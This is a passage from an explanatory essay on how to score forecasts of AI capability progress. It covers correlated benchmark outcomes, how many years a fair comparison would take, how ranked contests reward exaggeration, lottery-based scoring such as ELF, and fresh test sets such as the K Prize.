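The benchmark studies also found differences between models that the main dimension doesn't capture. Epoch AI found a second, weaker dimension that it calls "Claudiness", on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. In Ho and colleagues' results, Claude models likewise did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Zhu used models' other scores to predict their scores on four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work.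 An overall average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, but the average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

The main dimension may also be weakening. Krakauer found that four benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.90 among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 0.43 among models released between September 2024 and the end of 2025. The 0.43 figure is weak evidence because it comes from just four models. Epoch AI's WeirdML results also did not accelerate when the other three measures did. Epoch AI points out that those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. Skills that are harder to check may have progressed differently.

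An organizer could lower the average correlation by mixing in questions on revenue, regulation and public opinion. That would add independent evidence, but some of it would measure a different skill, since someone who predicts opinion polls well may be unable to predict how good next year's models will be.

Adding correlated questions to a set of independent ones can also make the score less reliable. Suppose 15 questions are independent and another 15 have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The average correlation over all 30 is 0.12, so their plain average is worth only 6.7 independent questions, while the 15 independent questions alone would be worth 15. This happens because half the score now depends on the general pace of progress.

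### How many years would a comparison take?

Suppose A really is the better forecaster, and *δ* is how much lower A's Brier score would be on average over a very long series of questions. With *m* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of *s*/√*m*. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, *δ* must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80% chance). Since 2.8² is 7.84, the number of independent questions required is

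*m* = 7.84 × (*s*/*δ*)².

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a fuller version of this formula to people who design tests of language models. For example, the comparison requires 441 independent questions if the true difference is 0.02 and the spread is 0.15, and 71 if the true difference is 0.10 and the spread is 0.30.

If a year supplies only two to five independent AI events, the first comparison would take about 90 to 220 years and the second 14 to 35. The range of two to five is an assumption. The effective-number formula gives that range for a large set of questions with a correlation from 0.5 down to 0.2, and the benchmark studies make it plausible but don't establish it.

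#### Are these inputs realistic?

The spread and the true difference are related, so they cannot vary independently. MacKay (2025) studied luck and skill in football prediction contests in *Who has the best probabilities?*. The spread that outcomes cause in the Brier difference is no larger than the typical gap between the two forecasters' probabilities, and it is largest for events that are really 50–50. If the better forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the true difference is the square of the gap. A gap of 15 percentage points therefore gives a spread of up to 0.15 and a true difference of 0.0225, close to the first case. A gap of 30 points gives a spread of up to 0.30 and a true difference of 0.09, close to the second.

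On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the eventual outcomes probabilities 6 to 23 percentage points higher than the superforecasters did. If the experts' probabilities had been exactly right, their true advantage would have been 0.026, with a spread of 0.15. Detecting that advantage reliably would take about 250 independent questions, or 50 to 125 years at two to five questions a year.

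| Comparison | Spread | True difference | Independent questions | Years at 5 to 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, small difference | 0.15 | 0.02 | 441 | 88–220 |
| Illustrative, large difference | 0.30 | 0.10 | 71 | 14–35 |
| Tournament AI questions, if the experts were right | 0.15 | 0.026 | about 250 | 50–125 |

Figures from general forecasting are similar. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a contest in which AI systems forecast Polymarket questions. They calculate that a system would need about 350 predictions to show an advantage of 0.02 over the market price, and about four times as many to show 0.01. The advantages in their simulations ranged from 0.008 down to 0.003, which would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to show.

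*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports how much language models' log scores changed after the models deliberated over 202 questions. The spread of the changes ranged from 0.117 to 0.308 depending on the setup, so the smallest average change the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.023 to 0.061. Log scores and Brier scores use different scales, but small differences are hard to detect with either.

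Such numbers are manageable when there are many varied questions. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* reports that professional forecasters led the best bot by 8.9 points in late 2024, based on 96 weighted questions. The margin of error implies a spread of about 49 points per question, so confirming a lead of that size would take roughly 240 independent questions. Metaculus could collect those in two or three seasons.

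#### Why the tournament looked decisive

The experts' actual lead on the four AI questions averaged 0.24, much larger than 0.026, and they were ahead on all four. An ordinary significance test gives a *p*-value of about 0.015, so it seems that four questions, rather than 250, are enough to establish the experts' lead.

That test assumes independence, and correlated results make its standard error too small for two reasons. Four correlated questions may provide only as much evidence as a smaller number of independent ones. A common cause also makes the four differences look alike, so the test underestimates their spread. On average, the variance measured within one period is (1 − *r*) times the true variance, where *r* is the correlation. If *r* was 0.5, the standard error should be 2.2 times as large, and the *p*-value rises to about 0.1. With 30 questions at the same correlation, the standard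 error should be 5.6 times as large.

Another possible reason for the big lead is that fast progress was much more likely than even the experts thought. If each outcome had a 90% chance, the experts' true advantage was about 0.21, and two independent questions would have been enough to show it. The number of independent questions needed therefore ranges from 2 to 250, depending on how likely these outcomes were in 2022, which nobody can observe.

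The long waiting times therefore apply when two forecasters differ modestly and one of them is about right. Larger errors show up sooner. If one forecaster keeps giving 2% to events that have a 50% chance, and another gives them 50%, telling the two apart takes about 34 independent questions, or 7 to 17 years.

### A hospital has this problem too

The mortality challenge's final test included 168,708 patients, enough to compare the models precisely for patients at UW Medicine in 2019. Because those patients all came from one health system in one year, together they provide only one observation about which model copes best as medicine changes.

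The effective-number formula shows why. Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a correlation of 0.001 between any two patients, because a change in diagnosis codes makes one model less accurate for thousands of patients at once. If the score is an average over patients, as the Brier score is, the 168,708 patients provide as much evidence as 994 independent ones, and a million patients would provide no more than 1,000 independent ones.

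Conditions mattered a lot in the challenge. UW-biostat's AUROC was 0.116 higher than AI4Life's in the final test, but 0.007 lower both on the leaderboard and when the organizers re-split the data. Differences between individual patients could not produce a swing that large. The organizers resampled the patients 10,000 times, but this could not reveal the effect of the conditions, because every resampled set came from the same hospital and year. Similarly, resampling the questions in a forecasting contest shows how the ranking depends on the choice of questions, but not how it depends on the pace of AI progress, which is the same in every sample.

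Medical researchers can get more observations without waiting. The organizers hold the frozen programs and could run them at other hospitals, each with its own patients and coding habits. Ten hospitals would still provide less evidence than ten independent ones, since a pandemic or a new national treatment guideline would affect them all in the same year.

There is only one history of AI progress, so more evidence about its general pace has to come from more years. Each year also needs new forecasts. Paleka and colleagues recommend changing both the date when forecasters make their predictions and the period the questions cover, so that a hidden cause such as an election affects only one round. Someone who forecasts 2027, 2028 and 2029 at once may rely on the same guess about the pace of progress for all three. Someone who makes a new forecast each January can take account of the previous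 year's surprise, which makes that year's result a more independent test.

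## Does ranking forecasters reward bold bets over honest ones?

Ranking forecasters can reward bold bets over honest forecasts, especially when many questions depend on the same factor, as questions about AI tend to. The Brier and log scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. But when a contest gives its prize to the top scorer, exaggerating often improves a forecaster's chance of winning.

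Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues give an example with one question and two forecasters in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021). One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival will say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins whenever it does happen. Exaggerating worsens her expected score but raises her chance of winning, by her estimate, from 20% to 80%.

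### Ten questions that depend on one coin toss

Suppose a contest asks ten questions about what AI will achieve next year. If progress is fast, all ten answers will be yes, and if it is slow, all ten will be no. The two outcomes are equally likely, and nobody can know more than that. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who says 90% on every question scores 0.01 if progress is fast and 0.81 if it is slow. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse than 0.25, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time.

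Now let 50 people enter, of whom 40 are honest and ten gamble, five in each direction.

| Entrants | Forecast | Score if fast | Score if slow | Average score | Each one's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 10% |
| 40 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 10% |

Whatever happens, five gamblers tie for first place and the organizers draw lots to choose the winner. The winning score of 0.01 looks impressive, but anyone who gambles the same way next year should expect a score of 0.41.

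If all 50 entrants were honest, each would have a 2% chance of the prize, and any one of them could raise it to 50% by forecasting 90% instead. Others would then have a reason to switch too, and to go further, since 95% beats 90% when progress is fast. The contest could settle with 25 entrants forecasting 100% and 25 forecasting 0%. Each would again have a 2% chance, and nobody could do better by changing alone, but the average Brier score would have doubled to 0.5.

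The average of all 50 forecasts would still be 50%, so someone who wanted only the crowd's view would lose nothing. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Exaggeration harms people who rely on individual forecasts or use the ranking to decide whom to trust.

The outcomes don't have to be this closely linked. In the secret-coin example from Paleka and colleagues, a secret toss gives every visible coin either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. A forecaster who says 50% throughout gets an average log score of −0.69. One who bets on the secret toss, by always saying two-thirds or always saying one-third, expects −0.64 if the bet is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. If one forecaster bets each way, the honest one usually comes second, and does so more often as the number of questions grows.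 With ten visible coins, the honest forecaster wins only if exactly five land heads, which has a 14% chance. With 100 coins, the honest forecaster's chance of winning falls to about 4%.

### What contest winners say they did

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed mathematically that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 100%. Some successful contestants have said they do something similar.

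In *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023), Alexander describes a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 possible events of 2022. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. He looked for fairly likely outcomes that few other entrants would predict. He thought people were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have given on each one alone, because "last place was no worse than second." He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

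Kupyn's bet on an invasion worked like the bet on fast progress in the example. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, wrote on his entry that he was deliberately overconfident because he cared only about his chance of doing very well. Witkowski and colleagues describe a third case, a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modeled what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

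These winners may also have been very good forecasters. In the 2022 contest, the median superforecaster outscored 84% of the other participants, so the ranking reflected skill as well as luck. But the top finisher is the person most likely to have been both skilled and lucky.

### Luck can decide a contest of honest forecasters

A lucky entrant can win a forecasting contest even if nobody gambles on purpose. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 independent questions. The best entrant knew the true probabilities exactly, and the worst was off by about 30 percentage points on each question, too high or too low at random. When two entrants' typical errors differed by 5 points, the more accurate one usually had about a 75% chance of scoring better. Yet the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the few most accurate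 entrants never won.

This happens because the best entrants give almost the same forecasts and so get almost the same score. The others' forecasts vary more, and some happen to err toward the actual outcomes. For example, if 100 events each have a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random expects a total of 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. If a hundred such people enter, at least one will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

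The paradox depends on some entrants being nearly perfect. When Aldous gave the best entrant an error of 15 points and the worst 45, the better forecasters won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. He also assumed entrants' errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction, so their forecasts differ less from one another than in his model.

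When a contest has few questions, exaggerating forecasts helps even a perfect forecaster place near the top. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated contests with five independent questions and 30 other entrants. An honest perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many simulated distortions. With more than about ten questions, the incentive to distort any one of them was much smaller.

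A forecaster who is far ahead can gain by hedging even when there are many questions, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Suppose she knows that each of ten independent events has a 90% chance, while everyone else says 50%. If she says 90%, she needs at least eight events to happen to win outright, which has a 93% chance. If she says 70%, she needs only seven, which has a 99% chance. They prove that this incentive exists for any large number of questions but becomes tiny. With 32 questions, the honest forecast already wins more than 99.9% of the time.

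### Why a gamble would rarely win a DREAM challenge

Entrants gain little from random exaggeration in a DREAM challenge with thousands of patients. In Aldous's example, where every event has a 50% chance, an entrant who randomly says 40% or 60% has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions, but less than a 0.1% chance over 1,000. The mortality challenge's final test had far more than 1,000 patients, and their deaths were mostly unrelated.

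Betting on an unusually deadly year wouldn't have helped either. Raising every patient's predicted risk wouldn't have changed the order of the patients, so the team's AUROC would have stayed the same. The teams could still gamble on drift, for instance by guessing which diagnosis codes the hospital would change. Luck also matters more in small test sets, such as the last COVID-19 set, which had 16 hospitalizations.

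### Rules that distort forecasts in other ways

Sempere and Lawsen point out that ranking people by their average Brier score also rewards them for skipping hard questions. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected score on it would be worse than 0.16. Organizers can prevent this by requiring an answer to every question, or by using the crowd's median for any question a forecaster skips.

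They also found a flaw in how the platform Good Judgment Open averaged forecasters' daily scores. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening exactly two weeks after a question opens, and the question otherwise stays open for a year and resolves as no. Forecasts from the first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only about 4% of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% for those two weeks. Many AI questions have this form, because they can resolve as yes on any day a system reaches a milestone but resolve as no only at the deadline. Organizers can remove the incentive by basing each day's weight on the question's planned length instead of how long it actually stayed open.

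Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. In the later rounds of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress, Metaculus required each participant to publish at least three comments. One top-ten forecaster on the platform told Sempere and Lawsen that they now commented less, especially in tournaments with prize money.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if it picks the winner by a fixed rule, without any randomness. They therefore propose a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting). With the Brier score, it works as follows:

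1. For each entrant, subtract the Brier score on each question from 1, and average the results. Call this average *R*. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.
2. Start each of the *n* entrants with an equal chance, 1/*n*.
3. Raise or lower that chance according to how far the entrant's *R* is above or below the average *R* of all the others.
4. Draw one winner using these chances.

An entrant's chance of winning is therefore

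(1/*n*) × (1 + *R* − average *R* of the others).

Entrants can't change the others' scores, so they maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score. Under the Brier score, they do that by forecasting honestly. This holds no matter how strongly the outcomes are correlated. In the contest with 50 entrants, each honest forecaster has a 2.07% chance of the prize whether progress is fast or slow. A gambler has a 2.56% chance after a correct guess and 0.92% after a wrong one, which averages 1.74%.

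The drawback is that ELF picks a winner nearly at random. The expression in brackets can never exceed 2, so nobody in a contest of 50 can have more than a 4% chance of winning, even with perfect forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen warn that if a much better forecast only slightly improves the odds of winning, people have little reason to work hard on it. ELF also needs a score with fixed limits, so it can't use the log score.

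A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost always picks the most accurate forecaster. But it guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if entrants believe the questions are independent. In the fast-or-slow contest, the gamblers who guessed right would have the best odds in every lottery, so with enough questions one of them would almost certainly win.

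*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a lottery that can handle some correlation between questions. Each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to e^(*ηS*), where *S* is the entrant's total score and *η* is a small number that the organizers choose. A smaller *η* makes the lottery more random and keeps forecasts closer to what entrants believe. The paper's guarantee covers questions that fall into small groups, such as elections in the same state, with only weak links between groups. With 50 entrants, organizers would need about 360,000 questions, each in its own group, for a 95% chance of picking someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. With groups of ten, they would need 100 times as many. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer questions might be enough in practice. But the guarantee doesn't cover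 questions that all depend strongly on one factor, as questions about AI capabilities may depend on the pace of AI progress.

### Paying for scores, and repeating the contest

Organizers can avoid ranking by paying each entrant for their own score, for example $1,000 times (1 − Brier score). In the fast-or-slow contest, an honest entrant would receive $750, while a gambler would receive either $990 or $190, an average of $590. But paying 50 honest entrants would cost $37,500, and someone who knew nothing and said 50% to everything would also get $750. Cautious people might also move their forecasts toward 50% to make their pay more certain, which would gain them nothing in a lottery with one prize.

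Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, propose controlling the cost by paying each forecaster what their own forecast would have earned minus the average of what the others' would have earned. These differences add up to zero, so the organizers can fix their budget in advance, but forecasters who do worse than average must pay in unless the organizers add a subsidy. ELF adapts this idea to a single prize.

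Repeating the contest over several separate periods, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, makes it harder for any particular gambler to stay ahead. Someone who says either 90% or 10% on all ten questions each year must guess right in more than 70% of years to beat the honest forecaster. The chance of doing so over ten independent years is 5.5%. But if 49 gamblers guess at random against one honest forecaster, the chance that at least one of them is ahead after ten years is 94%. After 30 years, it is still 33%.

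Tests with people give less clear results than the theory. Weinhardt and Luckner (2007), in *How to pay traders in information markets?*, compared three groups of traders in a prediction market on the 2006 soccer World Cup. They paid one group a fixed amount, one by rank, and one in proportion to their final holdings. The group paid by rank made the most accurate predictions, which Weinhardt and Luckner attribute to the traders' aversion to risk. Ranking therefore doesn't always damage a group's forecasts. But the experiment measured market prices, not whether individuals stated their real beliefs, and soccer matches don't all depend on a common factor. There seems to be no published test of ELF with human forecasters, and Monroe and colleagues note that organizers still rarely use such lotteries.

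### AI forecasts without prizes

Most public forecasts about AI carry no prize, but reputation can have the same effect. Stein-Perlman was competing for the "eternal glory" that Alexander had promised the winner. Sempere and Lawsen warn that if reputation matters more than money, even a lottery will not remove the incentive to exaggerate, because forecasters can publicize their good results and keep quiet about the rest. They suggest keeping winners anonymous, though organizers might then have to offer larger prizes.

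The public also picks its winning forecasters without seeing everyone's forecasts. Suppose 1,000 commentators each guess at random every year whether AI progress will be fast or slow. If the years are independent, about 125 of them will be right in all of the first three years, and about 31 in all of the first five. If progress is fast throughout for one lasting reason, everyone who always says "fast" will have a perfect record. Some of these people may have understood that reason, but their records alone can't distinguish them from those who simply like bold predictions.

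How much this matters depends on what happens to forecasters whose bold predictions are wrong. Kupyn could gamble because a bad result had no consequences for him. A researcher who would lose credibility after a large error has a reason to stay close to the consensus, which is also dishonest if they believe something else. The public remembers some bold failures, such as the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI forecasters have a stronger incentive to gamble or to stay close to the consensus.

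The AI Digest survey for 2025, which published a ranking, shows no clear sign of widespread gambling. Respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome nearly 80% of the time. If many respondents had bet heavily on one scenario, their intervals would probably have been narrower and missed more often. But respondents gave intervals for only a few outcomes, and a few gamblers could take the top places without noticeably changing the average.

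AI forecasting systems can benefit from the same kind of luck without betting strategically. Paleka and colleagues warn that if developers test many models and keep the one with the best score, they may pick one that was overconfident about a factor common to many questions and happened to be right. It is unclear how often this happens, because current models are often inconsistent from one question to the next.

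## What would a fair scoring scheme for AI capability forecasts look like?

A fair scheme would count the general pace of AI progress only once, however many questions depend on it. It would compare forecasters with a simple rule as well as with one another, and it would test AI systems on problems written after the forecasts closed. Methods exist for all of this, but few have been used much in AI forecasting, and none can get several years' worth of evidence from one year.

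### Scoring a whole distribution against a frozen trend

A few problems can decide a yes-or-no question about a benchmark. The best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so a question about whether it would pass 80% would have resolved as yes by four or five problems out of 500. Organizers can avoid this by asking forecasters for percentiles of the score and scoring each one with the pinball loss, which is a proper scoring rule for percentiles (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*).

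The loss for each stated percentile is its distance from the outcome, multiplied by a weight. For a 90th percentile, the weight is 0.9 if the outcome is above the stated number and 0.1 if it is below. If the number is the forecaster's true 90th percentile, raising it by one point would lower the loss by 0.9 with a 10% chance and increase the loss by 0.1 with a 90% chance. The expected changes cancel out, so the forecaster has no reason to change the number.

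Suppose one forecaster gives 45%, 60% and 75% as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a benchmark score, and another gives 58%, 60% and 62%. If the result is 72%, their total losses are 9.0 and 16.4. If the result is 60%, the losses are 3.0 and 0.4. The second forecaster's narrower range gives a lower loss only when the result is close to 60%.

If the total covers every percentile instead of three, it is proportional to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS equals the sum of the Brier scores on every possible question of the form "Will the result be below *x*?", so it doesn't depend on any single threshold.

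A loss of 9.0 means little on its own, because some benchmarks are harder to predict than others. The organizers need a baseline, and a natural choice is a trend extrapolation frozen on the day entries close. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a baseline of this kind. The organizers should subtract the baseline's loss from the entrant's loss rather than divide by it. Dividing would give the most weight to outcomes near the baseline's forecast, where its loss is small, and entrants could gain by shifting their forecasts toward it.

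The result then depends on which trend the organizers choose. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.352 units a year on their capability scale before April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterward. On a benchmark with a slope of 2 where the best model now scores 50%, the slower trend would raise that score to 67% after a year and the faster one to 80%. Organizers who picked the trend after seeing the results could make many forecasters look good or bad. But a trend fixed at an awkward moment can still do fairly well. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, it only slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

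Better scoring can't help when results on a benchmark are already close to the maximum. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a 2026 review of research on AI-written code, puts the top SWE-bench Verified score in September 2026 at 97% and the third-best at 96.2%. A finer score also doesn't make outcomes independent, because they all still depend on the general pace of progress.

### Asking about the pace first

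Organizers can deal with this by first asking how likely fast progress is, and then how likely each outcome is if progress is fast and if it is slow. The log score then splits into a part for the pace and a part for everything else:

ln P(pace and outcomes) = ln P(pace) + ln P(outcome 1 given the pace) + ln P(outcome 2 given the pace) + …

The formula assumes that the forecaster treats the outcomes as independent of one another once she knows the pace.

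Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. She gives each of ten outcomes a 90% chance if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, so she gives each a 50% chance overall. Progress turns out to be fast, and all ten outcomes occur. Scoring each outcome separately at 50% gives her 10 × ln 0.5, or −6.93. Scoring the pace once, and then each outcome given that pace, gives her ln 0.5 + 10 × ln 0.9, or −1.75. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, but the first method penalizes her ten times for not knowing the pace, instead of once.

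The table adds a rival who gives fast progress a 90% chance and otherwise agrees with her.

| Forecaster and method | Fast, all ten occur | Slow, none occur |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on fast, outcomes scored alone | −6.93 | −6.93 |
| 90% on fast, outcomes scored alone | −1.98 | −17.15 |
| 50% on fast, split score | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| 90% on fast, split score | −1.16 | −3.36 |

When progress is fast, the rival leads by 4.95 if the organizers score only the outcomes, but by 0.59 if they use the split score. The 0.59 is ln(0.9/0.5), which counts the two forecasters' disagreement about the pace once.

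The second part of the score measures how well a forecaster predicted which abilities would lag, which the overall pace of progress would otherwise hide. Suppose progress is fast but only eight of the ten outcomes occur. A forecaster who gave all ten a 90% chance gets −5.45 on this part. One who gave those eight 95% and the other two 50% gets a better score, −1.80.

To use this method, the organizers have to define the pace. Ho and colleagues' capability scale is a reasonable candidate for measuring it. They fitted a line relating the scale to METR's time horizons using about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variation in time horizons among the rest. The median for the same test on individual benchmarks was 62%.

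The scale's numbers can shift whenever someone refits it with new data, and splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight. The organizers should therefore freeze the list of benchmarks and the method of calculation. They should also leave out any benchmark that the contest asks about, because otherwise the pace would be partly calculated from the outcomes it is supposed to explain.

Asking how far scores on the scale will rise is safer than asking whether progress will "accelerate". Ho and colleagues' method for detecting a doubling of the pace gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Applied to real data, it found that progress after April 2024 was 1.95 times as fast as before, so a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 2 would have resolved as "no" by a margin of only 0.05.

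The method requires more work from forecasters, and some of that work is never scored. Someone who gives fast progress a 5% chance has little reason to think hard about what would follow from it, since she expects the organizers to discard those answers. The outcomes may also stay correlated for reasons other than the pace of progress, such as how much companies are willing to spend on a single proof.

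People could also misread the answers as claims about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with mask mandates. A forecaster who thinks mandates save lives may still predict more COVID-19 deaths if a government imposes one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. For the same reason, a contest that asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores with and without a new AI law would not reveal what they think the law would do.

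### Testing fixed rules on many benchmarks

Another response to the shortage of years is to score forecasting methods instead of people. A researcher can test a fixed rule, such as extending a straight line through the previous two years of scores, on dozens of benchmarks and past dates, even though nobody can now make an honest forecast of 2024.

Zhang and colleagues did something similar with thousands of openly available models and six benchmarks. Their rule uses the computing power that went into a model's initial training to estimate a score that only 2% of comparable models should exceed. They ran three tests, each time fitting the rule on one period and testing it on models from the next three months. The share of new models below the predicted limit differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a rule that ignored computing power. Their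 rule's pinball loss was also about a fifth lower.

The rule was stable on four of the six benchmarks. It did worst on hard mathematics problems, where more of the new models than expected beat the limit. The estimated limit on that benchmark for a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. Zhang and colleagues also tested the rule only within the range of computing power that earlier models had used, so their results show how well it works for models of familiar size a few months later. Forecasting the best score a year ahead would also require predicting how much computing power companies will use.

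A rule can also pass a test because its predicted range is too wide to miss easily. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) presents a formula, frozen in March 2026, that predicts a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from its SWE-bench Verified score. The typical error on the 34 models used to fit it was 8.2 points. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicts 87% on GPQA Diamond, with a 95% range from 71% to 104%, even though scores can't exceed 100%. Claude Opus 4.7, released the following month, scored within 2.9 points of the prediction, but the range was so wide that almost any strong model would have passed.

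*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested predictions of which capabilities, across technology in general, would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023. Across 2,393 predictions, adding 20 product indicators to four measures of past progress lowered the AUROC in most years and made the higher probabilities overconfident. This supports using a simple trend as the baseline, rather than a rule with more inputs.

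A language model can serve as a fixed method too. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) records several models' forecasts of future benchmark scores. GPT-5.4 predicted that scores without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027. Nobody can grade this forecast yet. The models' forecasts for GPQA Diamond are all close to 100%, so scores on this benchmark probably won't show which model forecasts best.

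Running a rule on past dates brings back some of the problems of backtests. Even a straight line may reflect hindsight, because the researcher who chose it over a curve may have known what happened. The data may also have changed since. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

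AI benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI reports an error rate of 43% in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath and rescales old scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. If the 40.7% score used to resolve AI Digest's question came from those tiers, it would become about 71%. A forecast of 40%, which was less than a point off on the old scale, would then be about 31 points too low.

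*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects more generally that trend extrapolation is only as reliable as its benchmarks, which models can max out, see in training or learn to game. Running a forecasting rule more often also adds less evidence than the number of results suggests. One-year forecasts made every month for three years give 36 results per benchmark, but consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 months, and all the benchmarks went through the same change of pace in 2024.

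### Writing the test after forecasts close

A benchmark's makers can't control what happens to it after they publish it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were broken, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Screening by 93 paid software developers before publication had not protected the older test either.

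The K Prize tried to solve this by gathering the test after entries closed. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to solve 90% of a new set of SWE-bench problems. His blog post *Konwinski Prize* (2024) explains that SWE-bench publishes its test set and takes its problems from public code that most models have trained on. His team adapted SWE-bench's method of collecting problems to build a fresh set, and Kaggle hosted the competition. Entrants could use only models whose code and weights (the numbers that training produces) were public.

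The first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams. The organizers began collecting the test problems only after that, according to Konwinski (2025) in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*. The winner, a solo developer from Brazil, solved 9 of 120 problems (7.5%) and received $50,000. Konwinski announced this in a July 2025 post, quoted in ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%*.

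The best SWE-bench Verified score at that time was about 75%. Leaked answers may not explain the whole difference, because the two results came from very different systems. The K Prize excluded the leading companies' closed models, and Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* reports that Konwinski wanted to encourage small developers and small models. The new problems may also have been harder. Measuring the effect of leakage would require running the same model on old and new problems of equal difficulty. The winner's score is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%, because there were only 120 problems.

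A yearly forecasting contest needs a test that will still be running when the forecasts come due. Konwinski promised another phase, but no results from a later round seem to have been published. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that LiveCodeBench Pro, which used to add problems every quarter, released its last public set for July to September 2025. Two other coding tests, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, still add tasks.

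*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), by Kaggle staff, argues that contests with new test problems are the most rigorous way to evaluate AI. Kaggle runs such contests, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one of them. Another kind occurs during the test, for example if the model can look up a solution online. The paper's categories are hard to apply, since two outside reviewers who used them often disagreed. Still, the example shows why organizers also need to control the test conditions.

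For forecasters, the main drawback of a new test is that nobody knows how hard it will be, so they have to predict the problem writers' choices as well as AI progress. The organizers can reduce this uncertainty by publishing sample problems before entries close, along with a reference model's score on them. They then run the same model, unchanged, on the final test. If it scores 40% on the samples and 30% on the final test, the final test was harder, and the organizers can adjust the results by a formula they fixed in advance. The adjustment is imperfect because a problem that is hard for an old model may be easy for a new one.

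### Predicting what other forecasters will say

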